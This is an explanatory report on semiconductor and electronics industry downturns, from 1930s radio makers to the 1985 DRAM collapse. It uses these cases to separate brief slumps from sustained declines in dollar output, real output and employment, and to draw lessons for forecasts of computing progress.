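# Sustained decline in the electronics and semiconductor industries: historical cases and what they imply for forecasts of computing

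## How to tell a slump from a sustained decline

World semiconductor sales rose from $139.0 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, an average of 6.8% a year, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers (SIA 2025). Sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, according to the association's research director (LaRocca 2026).

Sales have also fallen many times, which matters for forecasts of computing. These forecasts usually extend some version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling depends on firms continuing to pay for research and new factories. Forecasters can mostly ignore falls in sales if the industry always recovers quickly, but if it can shrink for a decade, a forecast that assumes steady improvement has to allow for that.

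A *sustained decline* is a period in which output or employment stays below its previous peak for five years or more, and a *slump* is a shorter fall. Applying this distinction takes care, because "output" can mean several things and a fall in one country or product can coincide with growth everywhere else.

### From silicon to finished equipment

Chip production starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon up to 300 millimeters across. A factory called a fab builds circuits on each wafer with machines bought from specialized equipment makers. Workers and machines then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them, and electronics manufacturers mount the chips in phones, cars, servers and other products. Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips, while others, such as Nvidia, only design them and pay a contract manufacturer such as TSMC of Taiwan to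 manufacture them. LaRocca estimates that chips make up more than 95% of the value of an AI server rack, which holds over 4,500 of them.

Logic chips and memory chips both recur in this history. Logic chips perform calculations, and Oxman (2026), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, likened them to the brains of a device. Memory chips store data. The main types are DRAM, which holds what a computer is currently working on, and flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Memory chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so buyers choose largely on price, and the price swings widely.

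A fab takes years to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined about 635 new fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 and found an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits and design. Japan was fastest at 584 days, and Southeast Asia was slowest at 781. American projects slowed from an average of 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The construction firm Exyte reports a wider gap between countries, with a fab taking about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the longer American time to slow permits and to building crews that do not work around the clock.

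The physical requirements explain much of the delay. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The site has to be almost free of vibration. Each of the most advanced machines for printing circuits ships in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

### The silicon cycle

This delay is the main cause of the silicon cycle, the industry's recurring swing between shortage and glut. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, listed the other causes at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Chips go out of date quickly, so makers have to sell excess stock at whatever price they can get instead of holding it until demand returns. A fab costs billions of dollars, and its owner can recover little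 of that by selling it. Demand also comes in bursts, as it did with the personal computer boom of the early 1990s and the spread of the internet from about 1995.

Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, studied one DRAM cycle in detail, from 2006 to 2008. It began with a shortage. Samsung had moved some production lines from DRAM to flash, and computer makers had underestimated their 2006 sales, partly because China had become the second-largest PC market. Prices rose, and at the end of 2006 the operating margins of six leading DRAM makers ranged from 12% to 43%.

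The makers then ordered more capacity, expecting Microsoft's Windows Vista, due in January 2007, to at least double the memory in an average PC. Credit was cheap, and Taiwan's financial sector alone lent Taiwanese DRAM firms about $25 billion. The Japanese maker Elpida and its Taiwanese partner Powerchip set out to build four fabs together. Every firm was responding to the same high price, and none could know how much capacity the others would add.

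Demand fell short of the new capacity as many customers put off buying Vista, and by April 2007 contract prices had dropped close to the cash cost of production. Most makers kept expanding anyway, in what journalists called a game of chicken, and Samsung's DRAM output in the second quarter of 2007 was 31% higher than a year before. According to Lee, makers expanded because a DRAM firm survives by cutting its cost per bit faster than its rivals, and larger volumes and newer machinery both lower that cost. A firm that cut back alone would have ended up with higher costs than its rivals while the glut continued.

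Then the financial crisis sharply reduced demand, and prices collapsed. One standard chip fell from a 2008 high of $2.29 to $0.58 in the last quarter. Some chips sold for less than their materials cost. Powerchip, Elpida and the Korean maker Hynix announced cutbacks only in September 2008, after more than a year of losses. By March 2009, Powerchip was using 23% of its capacity and Samsung 89%. The German maker Qimonda had declared bankruptcy that January, and Elpida followed in 2012. *2025 Silicon Wafer Market* (2025), from the suppliers' trade association SEMI, describes the same sequence in downturns generally: prices fall, chipmakers cut investment, customers run down their stocks, and the market recovers.

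Lee expected the DRAM cycle to fade. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were left as major producers, and entry was too expensive for newcomers, so Lee thought restraint would become easier. But the cycle continued, and the remaining producers still misjudged demand. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and a severe DRAM shortage followed.

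In *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, Hutcheson (2026), an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, counts 14 downturns since 1963, about one every 4.4 years. Their severity correlates poorly with how much chipmakers overspent beforehand. The DRAM story might suggest that more overspending leads to a deeper slump, but in Hutcheson's account people remember the cases that fit this theory and forget the others. Hutcheson attributes downturns to the long lag between spending and output, combined with unforeseen short-term swings in demand, and argues that the trigger is always on the demand side.

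Lee and Hutcheson agree about the lag and disagree less than they seem to. Lee studied one product in one unusually severe episode, in which rivalry and easy credit clearly made things worse, while Hutcheson describes all chips over six decades. Forecasters should give more weight to the broader record, which suggests that heavy spending by chipmakers on factories and equipment is weak evidence about how bad the next slump will be. Demand is also very hard to foresee over the time it takes to build a fab. In autumn 2024, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry body whose figures are the usual measure of world chip sales, expected sales of $738.6 billion in 2026. On December 1, 2026, it expected $1,803 billion for the same year, as the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026) reported in *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027*. A company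 that sized a fab to the 2024 forecast would have been finishing it in a market more than twice as large, in dollars, as the one it had planned for.

Swings in demand grow as they move up the supply chain. In the downturns Hutcheson studied, chip sales fell by 8% on average and equipment sales by 20%. Equipment sales fall further because chipmakers buy machines partly to expand. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines, and each year it replaces 10 and adds 10 more to keep up with growth. If growth stops, it orders 10 machines instead of 20, so the equipment maker loses half its business even though chip output has not fallen. The same effect amplifies booms. SEMI (2026) reported on December 3 that equipment billings rose 45% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $48.84 billion, as chipmakers responded to the AI boom.

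### Measures that can move in opposite directions

Most headlines about the industry concern *dollar output*, the value of what firms produce or sell at current prices. This figure appears first, but it mixes quantity with price. The third quarter of 2026 is an extreme case. Global semiconductor sales were $517.7 billion, and the September figure was 146.8% higher than a year earlier (ПРАЙМ, 2026, *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%*). Monthly figures are three-month averages (I-Connect007, *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*), so the 146.8% describes the whole quarter. Over the same twelve months, the area of silicon wafers shipped to chipmakers rose 13.4% (SEMI, 2026).

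Sales per square inch of wafer therefore more than doubled. Some of the increase came from a shift toward more valuable AI chips, and some from timing, since a wafer takes months to become a chip. Much of it came from higher prices. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, estimated in April that DRAM would cost 125% more in 2026 than in 2025, and flash 234% more.

Wafer area is one of the *unit* measures, which count physical things such as chips sold, wafers started or square inches of silicon. Unit measures are useful because they exclude prices, but they also exclude quality. A square inch of silicon carries far more transistors now than it did in 1990, yet it counts the same in the area figure. Area and revenue can also move in opposite directions within the wafer business. In 2025 wafer makers shipped 5.8% more silicon but took in 1.2% less revenue (SEMI 2026).

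*Real output* is meant to capture both quantity and quality. Statisticians calculate it by dividing dollar output by a *price deflator*, an index of the industry's prices relative to a base year. If a chip doubles in capability but sells at the old price, a good deflator falls, so real output rises. Real output comes closer than the other measures to showing how much computing hardware the industry produced, but it is also the most prone to error, because economists disagree about how accurately chip price indexes capture quality.

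*Employment* can fall because demand has fallen, because production has moved abroad, or because each worker produces more. *Research spending* goes toward products that firms will sell years later. By LaRocca's figures, American chip companies spent a record $76.8 billion on research and development in 2025, about 18% of their sales. For forecasts of future chips, a long fall in research spending would be more worrying than a bad year for revenue, though spending doesn't guarantee results.

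One year of American data shows how far these measures can diverge. The figures cover US factories that make semiconductors and other electronic components. They come from three annual U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics indexes, each set to 100 in 2017: *Employment for Manufacturing*, *Output per Worker for Manufacturing* and *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing*.

| Index (2017 = 100) | 1997 | 1998 | 1998 divided by 1997 |
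|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 177.772 | 180.908 | 1.018 |
| Output per worker | 19.057 | 23.649 | 1.241 |
| Price deflator | 466.164 | 352.338 | 0.756 |

Real output is the number of workers multiplied by what each one produces:

1.018 × 1.241 = 1.263

So real output rose by about 26%, nearly all of it from higher output per worker. Dollar output is real output multiplied by price:

1.263 × 0.756 = 0.955

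Multiplying the factors shows that dollar output fell by about 5%. Adding the percentage changes instead (1.8 plus 24.1 minus 24.4) would wrongly give a rise of 1.5%.

American component makers had a slump in 1998 when output is measured in dollars, but not when it is measured in real terms. Their dollar output fell that year, while their real output grew faster than that of most branches of manufacturing and employment rose slightly. In 1999, employment fell 3.3% and real output rose 36%. The slump in dollar output lasted only one year, because an 11% rise in 1999 took it above its 1997 level.

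### World, country and product

Regional sales figures also need careful reading. They record where customers take delivery, so a fall in one region's sales does not necessarily mean that its chip industry is declining. For example, I-Connect007 reported that sales in Japan fell 4.7% in 2025, while world sales grew 25.6% by the first count. Libnanews similarly cautions that the regional totals in the WSTS forecast do not measure what factories in each region produce.

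When a California company designs a chip, a Taiwanese fab manufactures it and a server assembler in Mexico buys it, the sale belongs to an American firm, the production took place in Taiwan, and the revenue appears under the Americas. All three attributions are correct, but they can show very different trends over time. LaRocca reports that US-headquartered firms made 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984. Yet the share of world manufacturing capacity located in the United States fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to SIA's *2025 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2025). Whether the American semiconductor industry declined over those decades therefore depends on whether the term refers to companies or factories.

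The capacity figures are shares, and a country's share can fall while its own capacity grows, if other countries' capacity grows faster. A drop from 37% to 10% means that American capacity itself shrank only if world capacity grew less than 3.7-fold over the period. Showing a sustained decline requires a series of absolute levels, such as jobs, dollars or real output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series are the right kind of evidence for what happens inside the country, because they cover production in the United States regardless of who owns the plant.

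Products diverge as much as countries do. The WSTS forecast of December 2026 has memory sales rising 345% over the year, analog chip sales 20% and sensor sales 0.6%. Memory accounts for about 79% of the total expected increase, so a later collapse in memory prices could lower total world sales with little effect on other chipmakers. Old and new generations of the same product can also diverge. According to Flamm, fabs that had been state of the art in 1997 fell to between 70% and 80% of capacity in the 2001 downturn, while plants making the latest generation still ran as close to full as they could.

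### The five-year test

The five-year threshold is a convention, but the figures above roughly justify it. Downturns have come roughly every 4.4 years, and VerWey says a fab typically takes two to four years to build. Five years is therefore usually long enough for a full round of cancelled orders, shrinking stocks and new investment, so the silicon cycle alone doesn't explain a longer fall well. A three-year threshold would include some drawn-out slumps, and a ten-year threshold would exclude declines that ended many people's careers.

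Like any rule based on a previous peak, the test has weaknesses. It can't identify a sustained decline until years after it starts, so one that began in 2024 could not qualify before 2029. The result also depends on what caused the peak. If a shortage doubles prices for a year, dollar sales may stay below that year's level for a long time, even as the industry ships more and better chips every year. A sustained decline in dollar sales after a price spike is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than the same decline in real output.

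The American series contain an early case that meets the test for a sustained decline in employment but not in real or dollar output. Employment in semiconductors and components peaked in 1988 at 169.7 on the Bureau's index, fell to 144.6 in 1992, and was just short of the peak in 1996, at 168.6. It did not pass the 1988 level until 1997, and eight years below the peak counts as a sustained decline. Real output, calculated from the same series by the same multiplication, rose in each of those years and in 1996 was 4.8 times its 1988 level, while dollar output more than doubled.

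## Contractions from the Great Depression to 1975

The electronics industry's first deep contraction came in the Great Depression, before the transistor was invented. Electronics in the 1920s was mostly radio, which was booming. American manufacturers shipped $440 million of radios, phonographs and parts in 1929, 62.6% more than in 1927, according to the preliminary census figures in Heinl Radio Business Letter's *Census Shows Radio Industry's Growth* (1930). By 1932 radio sales had fallen by about three-quarters. Some forecasters have argued that computing kept improving through the Depression and the world wars, so it is useful to know how long the electronics industry took to recover.

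### Radio makers in the Depression

The answer depends on the measure. The figures for sets produced in the table below come from the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets*. The other figures are retail estimates by Caldwell (1950), a trade editor, in *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949*.

| Measure | 1929 | 1932 | First year above 1929 | Years below |
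|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets produced (Census Bureau) | 4.43 million | 2.45 million | 1934 | 4 |
| Sets sold (Caldwell) | 4.43 million | 3.00 million | 1935 | 5 |
| Retail value of sets (Caldwell) | $600 million | $140 million | 1946 | 16 |
| Retail value of all radio goods (Caldwell) | $843 million | $200 million | 1947 | 17 |

Measured in units, the case falls right at the five-year threshold, counting as a slump on the Census Bureau's figures and as a sustained decline on Caldwell's. The preliminary census for 1929 supports the longer period, because it counted 4.94 million sets, a level that production did not reach again until 1935.

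In dollars, radio clearly had a sustained decline. The government halted civilian production from April 1942 until late 1945, so the war years say little about demand, but by 1941 set sales had already spent twelve years below their peak. Prices explain the difference between units and dollars. The average set sold for about $136 in 1929, $47 in 1932 and $55 in 1936. Between 1929 and 1936, the number of sets sold rose by a factor of 1.86 and the average price fell to 0.40 of its old level:

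1.86 × 0.40 = 0.75

The industry sold 86% more radios in 1936 than in 1929 but took in 25% less money. Part of the fall in price came from a shift to smaller table models, so the average set was not the same product in both years. Without a price deflator that adjusts for quality, the date of recovery in real output is uncertain. Output had probably recovered by 1936, since lower quality would have offset the extra volume only if the average set was little more than half as good as in 1929.

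Lost consumer income was the main cause of the radio industry's contraction, but the industry was in trouble before incomes fell. Radio Broadcast reported in November 1929 that dealers' stocks had risen that spring even though dealers had cut their purchases sharply. The US Women's Bureau (1930) found radio factories in severe depression by the end of 1929. A price war ran from 1930 to 1933, and the number of radio factories fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Canada's radio output also fell, from $19.2 million in 1930 to $4.4 million in 1933, and was still only $11.4 million in 1936 (Government of Canada, 1937).

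The job figures are too incomplete to support a national conclusion. *Employment in Manufacturing, 1899-1939* (Fabricant, 1942) gives 35,500 wage earners in radios and phonographs in 1931, 32,900 in 1933 and 44,800 in 1935. But the census created this category only in 1931, after two years of contraction, so there is no 1929 figure for comparison.

The record is longer for Philadelphia, one of the main centers of production. *The Labor Force of the Philadelphia Radio Industry in 1936* (Palmer and Stoflet, 1938) uses an index of factory payrolls that peaked in 1930, fell steeply until 1933 and had not regained its peak by the spring of 1936. That decline meets the five-year test, although payrolls reflect wage cuts as well as lost jobs. Many people who had lost work also remained unemployed during the recovery. Atwater Kent, once the country's leading radio maker, stopped making radios in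 1936, and more than half of the workers it had laid off were still unemployed that September, while a fifth of the area's radio workers had never held a job before.

The radio industry was slow to see how bad the slump would get. A speaker quoted in the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1931) called 1930 a "so-called slump year" and cited trade estimates that production would rise again. Instead, retail radio sales fell 40% in 1931 and another third in 1932. The mood had recovered by September 1935, when a writer in the trade magazine Radio Today (1935) called the fall since 1929 "staggering" but expected a normal market of about 4.9 million sets a year, made up of replacements and purchases by new families. That estimate was too cautious, since Americans bought 8.2 million sets in 1936, but the writer's worry that cheap compact sets would hold down revenue was better founded. Even so, Zenith's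 profit for the year to April 1937 was higher than in any earlier year, including 1929 (Heinl Radio Business Letter, 1937).

The radio industry of the 1930s resembled today's chip industry in some ways. Palmer and Stoflet noted that a new invention could make finished sets obsolete overnight. Price competition drove out high-cost firms, as it later did in DRAM. But radio makers could adjust much faster. Most built only to order, and they hired for the busy season and laid workers off afterward. A new assembler could earn the basic wage within two to four weeks. Philadelphia's three main producers had switched to radio in the 1920s from batteries, phonographs and ignition systems, whereas a fab is far harder to convert or sell.

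Radio makers also competed differently from chipmakers. Scott and Ziebarth (2015), in *The Determinants of Plant Survival in the U.S. Radio Equipment Industry*, found that economies of scale had little effect on which radio plants survived the Depression, but that the parent company's ownership of a brand mattered. Memory chips are nearly interchangeable, so their makers lack this protection. Radio makers sold mainly to households, whereas chipmakers supply many industries. For these reasons, the sixteen years are a poor guide to how long a chip slump might last. The radio case shows, however, that dollar sales of an electronic product can stay depressed for a decade while people buy more units than ever.

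### Military electronics after 1945

World War II turned radio makers into military suppliers. *Status of the Electronic Industry* (Gernsback, 1955) cites figures from an executive of the radio company RCA that put the electronics industry's annual sales at $500 million in 1940 and $4.6 billion in 1945. A newspaper report, *Wartime Output of Radio Industry Sets Record*, put the radio industry's entire war output from September 1941 at about $7 billion. That averages less than $2 billion a year over four years, so the $4.6 billion figure probably uses a wider definition of electronics.

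The radio industry expected military orders to fall as the war ended. In November, Radio News' *For the Record* (1944) predicted a cut of at least 30% in military radio orders once Germany was beaten, and an output of 10 to 16 million civilian sets in the first year after conversion to civilian production. *Radio Markets After the War* (1944), from the radio engineers' professional institute, was more anxious. It described an urgent need to create "a vast demand for labor" for returning soldiers and to find uses for the plants and laboratories built during the war.

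In August 1945, the armed services sent 30,000 telegrams canceling most war contracts, according to Time's *The Primrose Path*. American industrial production in October was 30% below its high for the year. In September, at the height of the layoffs, 1.65 million men were out of work, compared with the eight million unemployed that pessimists had predicted. These figures cover the whole economy, and the number of jobs lost in electronics is uncertain.

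Civilian demand came back as Radio News had hoped. Caldwell's estimate for 1946 is 14 million sets. Retail sales of all radio goods reached $1.1 billion in 1947, then fell by about a third in two years as television was taking over. The Census Bureau counted 179,000 television sets produced in 1947, 3 million in 1949 and almost 7.5 million in 1950.

Military work recovered much more slowly. In 1951, during the Korean War, Robert Sprague, chairman of the manufacturers' trade association, expected military electronics production to peak at about $2.5 billion a year in the fall of 1952 and then decline (Television Digest, 1951). He thought military needs would not fill the industry's factories without an all-out war. Even if a sizable part of the $4.6 billion in 1945 was civilian or loosely defined, military output was very likely still below its wartime peak in 1952. That makes it a sustained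 decline, caused by canceled orders, although the figures don't show the low point or the year of recovery. They also don't show how long the electronics industry as a whole stayed below its 1945 level, because television replaced some of the lost military work.

### The transistor price collapse

The next boom was in transistors. Semiconductor sales rose from $15 million in 1954 to about $195 million a year in the late 1950s, according to Time's *Transistor Transition*. Industry experts expected sales of $350 million in 1960 and more than $1 billion in 1967, and investors were paying as much as 40 to 50 times earnings for electronics shares.

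Supply was also growing quickly. Japan became the largest producer of germanium transistors in 1959, and its manufacturers then expanded their factories or built new ones, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan became the world's largest producer of transistors*. In California, Fairchild Semiconductor had developed the planar process for making silicon transistors, which suited automated, high-volume production. Prices fell sharply in 1961.

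Transitron, which *Time* had named among the leaders in high-quality semiconductors, lost $663,000 in the first quarter of 1963, more than twice its loss a year earlier. Of 22 component makers reporting for that quarter, 12 had lower sales than the year before and 16 had lower earnings. Other firms grew while prices collapsed. Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors by the end of 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*.

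Across the industry, increased demand more than offset the 1961 price drop, according to Time's *Shocked Circuits*, an article from later in the 1960s about a fall in Fairchild's shares. If a price halves, the number sold has to more than double for dollar sales to rise. Transistor makers achieved such an increase in 1961, but radio makers had not in the 1930s. Transistors could go into computers, missiles and portable radios that had not existed before, whereas a household that already owned a radio had less use for a second one.

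New products also replaced old ones. Shipments of integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, grew from $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968, according to the History of Computer Communications. The federal government bought all of them in 1962 and 37% in 1968, so military and space programs sustained demand until commercial buyers arrived.

By 1970 the world semiconductor market was worth 870 billion yen, and the United States accounted for 48% of it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. At the exchange rate of the time, the world market was worth about $2.4 billion and the US share about $1.2 billion. The experts of the late 1950s were about right, or a few years early, though few of them can have foreseen the price collapse. The industry's dollar sales did not suffer a sustained decline in the 1960s, but sales of separate transistors may have dipped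 for a year or more as integrated circuits replaced them. It is unclear how many jobs were lost at firms like Transitron.

### The recessions of 1970–71 and 1974–75

By 1970 chipmakers had enough commercial customers for a general recession to hurt them, but the downturn did little to discourage founders. Don Hoefler, a journalist covering the chip companies around San Francisco, wrote soon afterward that 1970 was "not a vintage year for semiconductor start-ups," yet he counted four new ones, one more than in 1969. Industry sales figures for this slump are sparse, but it must have lasted well under five years, because chips were in short supply again by early 1974.

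The next slump was worse. Intel, then a young company, more than doubled its sales in 1974, to $134 million, but demand for its memory chips fell in both the third and fourth quarters. Its annual report, Intel (1974), gave several causes. Supply had overtaken demand, and the world economy was slowing. Customers were also using up the large stocks they had built during the shortage. They had little reason to buy ahead, since chips were easy to get again and usually became cheaper over time.

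When customers run down their stocks, their orders can fall much further than their use. Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps three months' supply, or 300 chips. If its use drops to 80 a month, it needs a stock of only 240. In the first month it can take 60 chips from stock and order just 20, so a 20% fall in use becomes an 80% fall in orders. Once the extra stock is gone, orders rise to 80 a month.

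A year later, Intel (1975) described the recession as "deeper and more persistent" than the one in 1970–71. Customers had mostly worked off their excess stock, but management saw no clear sign of renewed strength in components. It expected orders to pick up quickly once customers began using more chips and needed larger stocks again. Intel's revenue grew 1.7% in 1975, helped by sales of complete memory systems and electronic watches, but its profit fell 17.7%. The company was growing too fast to represent the whole industry, and its reports do not show how many jobs the industry lost.

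Even so, a sustained decline in sales after 1974 is very unlikely. On the figures above, American semiconductor sales grew by about 15% a year from the late 1950s to 1970. If growth had resumed at that pace after 1975, sales would have stayed below their 1974 level through 1979 only if they had fallen by more than 40% in 1975. A fall that large would be more than five times the 8% average in the downturns Hutcheson counted.

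## The slumps of 1985 to 1998 and the fear of American decline

The value of semiconductors shipped by American factories rose every year from 1975 to 1984, from $3.3 billion to $19.1 billion, and then fell for two years. Irwin (1996) gives these Census Bureau figures in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Earlier slumps had worried investors and employees, but this one also worried the Pentagon and Congress, because Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones at the same time and many experts thought the loss was permanent.

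### The collapse of 1985

The slump began with computers. American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell 8% in 1985. Pollack (1985) reported in *Semiconductor Industry Awaits Elusive End To Pitiless Slump as Layoffs, Losses Mount* that computer makers had ordered too many chips in 1984 and drew on their stocks the next year. Chip orders therefore fell much further than chip use, as they had in 1974.

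World sales of integrated circuits fell 18% in 1985, according to the *1986-1987 Newsletter Index* (1986) from the market research firm Dataquest. DRAM sales fell about 60%, by Irwin's account. The price of a 256-kilobit (256K) DRAM chip dropped from about $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. More specialized products escaped the slump. Sales of gate arrays, chips that the maker customizes for each buyer, rose 45.5%.

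The slump hit merchant firms hardest. These firms make chips to sell, unlike captive producers such as IBM, which then made chips for its own computers. American merchant firms earned a pre-tax profit of more than 14% of sales in 1984, but in 1985 they lost almost 10% of sales and used less than 45% of their capacity. Intel reported that its revenue fell 16% and its profit almost disappeared. Its chairman, Gordon Moore, called the slump the industry's worst shakeout in over a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Moves to Reduce Costs in Wake of Slump*. Mostek, a leading memory maker, planned to furlough 1,600 of the 4,800 workers at its Texas plant, Time reported.

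Merchant firms cut about 55,000 jobs in the first nine months of 1985, nearly 20% of their workforce. That implies a total of about 275,000 workers, far more than the Census Bureau counted in American semiconductor plants, so these figures probably include assembly workers overseas. Irwin describes a study that followed Californian semiconductor workers for two years after they lost their jobs in 1985. Their old employers rehired 57%, and other chip or high-technology firms hired 16%. The remaining 27% left for other sectors, where they earned 27% to 36% less than the workers who had been rehired.

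Forecasters missed the 1985 fall and underestimated the 1986 recovery. The Semiconductor Industry Association had predicted 22% growth for 1985, but by that autumn it expected a 17% fall. When it forecast 18% growth for 1986 at a Silicon Valley dinner, several people in the audience laughed, according to Pollack. World sales grew about 23% in 1986, according to WSTS, returning to roughly their 1984 level of $26 billion. Part of this growth came from the rising yen, which increased the dollar value of Japanese sales. Shipments from American factories fell another 4%.

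| Year | US shipments ($ billion) | US employees | US capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 19.1 | 192,300 | 2.82 |
| 1985 | 16.5 | 190,400 | 2.83 |
| 1986 | 15.8 | 172,900 | 2.22 |
| 1987 | 19.8 | 184,600 | 1.92 |
| 1988 | 22.6 | 179,400 | 2.68 |
| 1989 | 25.7 | 184,000 | 3.13 |
| 1990 | 26.0 | 181,800 | 3.44 |
| 1991 | 29.7 | 175,000 | 2.95 |

American shipments fell 17.5% in two years but passed their 1984 level in 1987, so in dollar output this was a slump. Employment, however, was still 9% below its 1984 level seven years later, which counts as a sustained decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index that peaked in 1988 does not show the 1984 peak because it starts only in 1987. It also covers other components. Capital spending recovered more slowly than shipments. It fell again in 1987, when shipments rose 25%, and did not pass its 1985 level until 1989.

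### Why American firms left DRAM

Fifteen American companies made 4K DRAMs in the 1970s, but by the end of 1985 Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American merchant firms still making DRAMs. Intel, Motorola, AMD and National Semiconductor had moved to other products, and Mostek had failed. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that American firms' peak share among merchant producers fell from 83% for 4K chips to 59% for 16K, 29% for 64K and 8% for 256K, with Japanese firms holding the rest.

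American chipmakers blamed dumping, which in US trade law includes selling below the cost of production plus a set profit. The Commerce Department ruled that Japanese firms had sold 64K DRAMs too cheaply by an average of about 21%. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a firm could cover its costs and still be found to be dumping. Only one Japanese firm supplied profit data that the department could verify, and its profit on 64K DRAMs in early 1985 exceeded the law's 8% minimum. The department assumed the same profit rate when it calculated fair prices for the other firms.

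Japan's share of the DRAMs used in the United States also fell, from 29.3% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985. Japanese firms could still have hurt American chipmakers, because their extra output lowered the world price wherever it was sold. But a government working group attributed three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue in 1985 to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. According to Tech Monitor, American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion.

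Others blamed American manufacturing. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, Japanese memory chips in the early 1980s probably had between a tenth and half as many defects as American ones. In 1986, 75% of the chips from Japanese firms worked, compared with 60% of those from American firms. Japanese firms also invested about 28% of their sales in plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16% for American firms. Most of the Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups with close ties to banks, so they could keep investing through a slump. American firms cut back in each recession and then ran short of capacity when demand returned, which let Japanese firms into the 16K memory chip market in the late 1970s.

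A glut is enough to explain why nearly everyone lost money in 1985. Prices had collapsed in the same way in 1974 and 1975, before Japan was a serious competitor. Differences in manufacturing and finance better explain why American firms in particular gave up. Deliberate underpricing may have contributed, but it has the weakest evidence of the three explanations.

### The trade agreement and SEMATECH

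The US government acted mainly on the dumping complaint. Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese firm's memory chips every quarter. The first minimum prices nearly doubled the American price of a 256K DRAM. In a secret letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan's administration imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, arguing that Japan was not keeping to the agreement.

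The Japanese government then pressed its firms to cut output. When demand for computers surged in 1988, DRAM prices rose at a stage when they would normally have fallen. The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Japanese makers earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, because Japanese firms made about 90% of the protected memory chips and American computer makers had to buy them.

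Texas Instruments and Micron did benefit, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But none of the firms that had left DRAM came back. Several American companies planned a joint DRAM venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and committed customers. High prices also helped Samsung and other Korean firms enter the market.

SEMATECH addressed manufacturing instead. In *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for about $200 million a year in federal money for a manufacturing research consortium. Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH that year, and the Pentagon contributed $100 million a year for five years. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits federal intervention with rescuing the industry.

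The share of American chips that worked rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while the Japanese figure rose to 93%. SEMATECH may have helped American manufacturing improve, but American firms were also copying Japanese quality control, and the two effects are hard to separate. But Langlois and Steinmueller attribute most of the recovery to personal computers, which created a huge demand for microprocessors and other logic chips that American firms were already good at designing. Being driven out of DRAM even helped some of these firms, because it forced them to concentrate on these more profitable products.

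### Which predictions of decline came true

The Defense Science Board expected that American chipmakers would "very soon" be competitive only in small specialty markets. It reasoned that firms learned to make advanced chips by making DRAMs in volume, so production of microprocessors and other chips would move abroad after DRAM production. Design and the equipment industry would then weaken. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added that the American industry was too fragmented.

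The fear of American decline seemed justified for a few years. American firms' share of world chip sales fell from almost 62% in 1980 to 37% in 1989. But they regained the lead in 1993 and had more than half the market by 1997, when Japan's share was down to 29%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*. Intel was weak enough in the 1980s to need a $250 million investment from IBM, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). In 1998 Intel's chip revenue exceeded that of the next three firms combined.

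The prediction failed because DRAM was less essential than the experts had thought. Once personal computers were selling in large numbers, firms could refine their manufacturing on microprocessors instead of DRAM. The many small companies that the MIT commission saw as a weakness could also change products quickly. More American chip companies started up in the mid-1980s than in any earlier period, most of them making custom chips.

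The forecasters were right that American merchant firms had lost the mass market for DRAM. In the four-megabit generation that followed, these firms' share peaked at only 2%. Warnings about dependence on foreign factories held up better than warnings about American companies. *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, predicted that American forces would depend on foreign suppliers for critical electronics within a decade. That date is hard to check, but many of the new American companies designed chips and paid Asian fabs to make them, and the US share of world manufacturing capacity kept falling long after American firms regained the lead in sales.

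Most of the alarm was about American firms' share of the market, which reached its low in 1989. But shipments from American factories rose 63% between 1986 and 1989, so a forecaster who took the loss of share to mean that the industry was shrinking would have been wrong even before the recovery.

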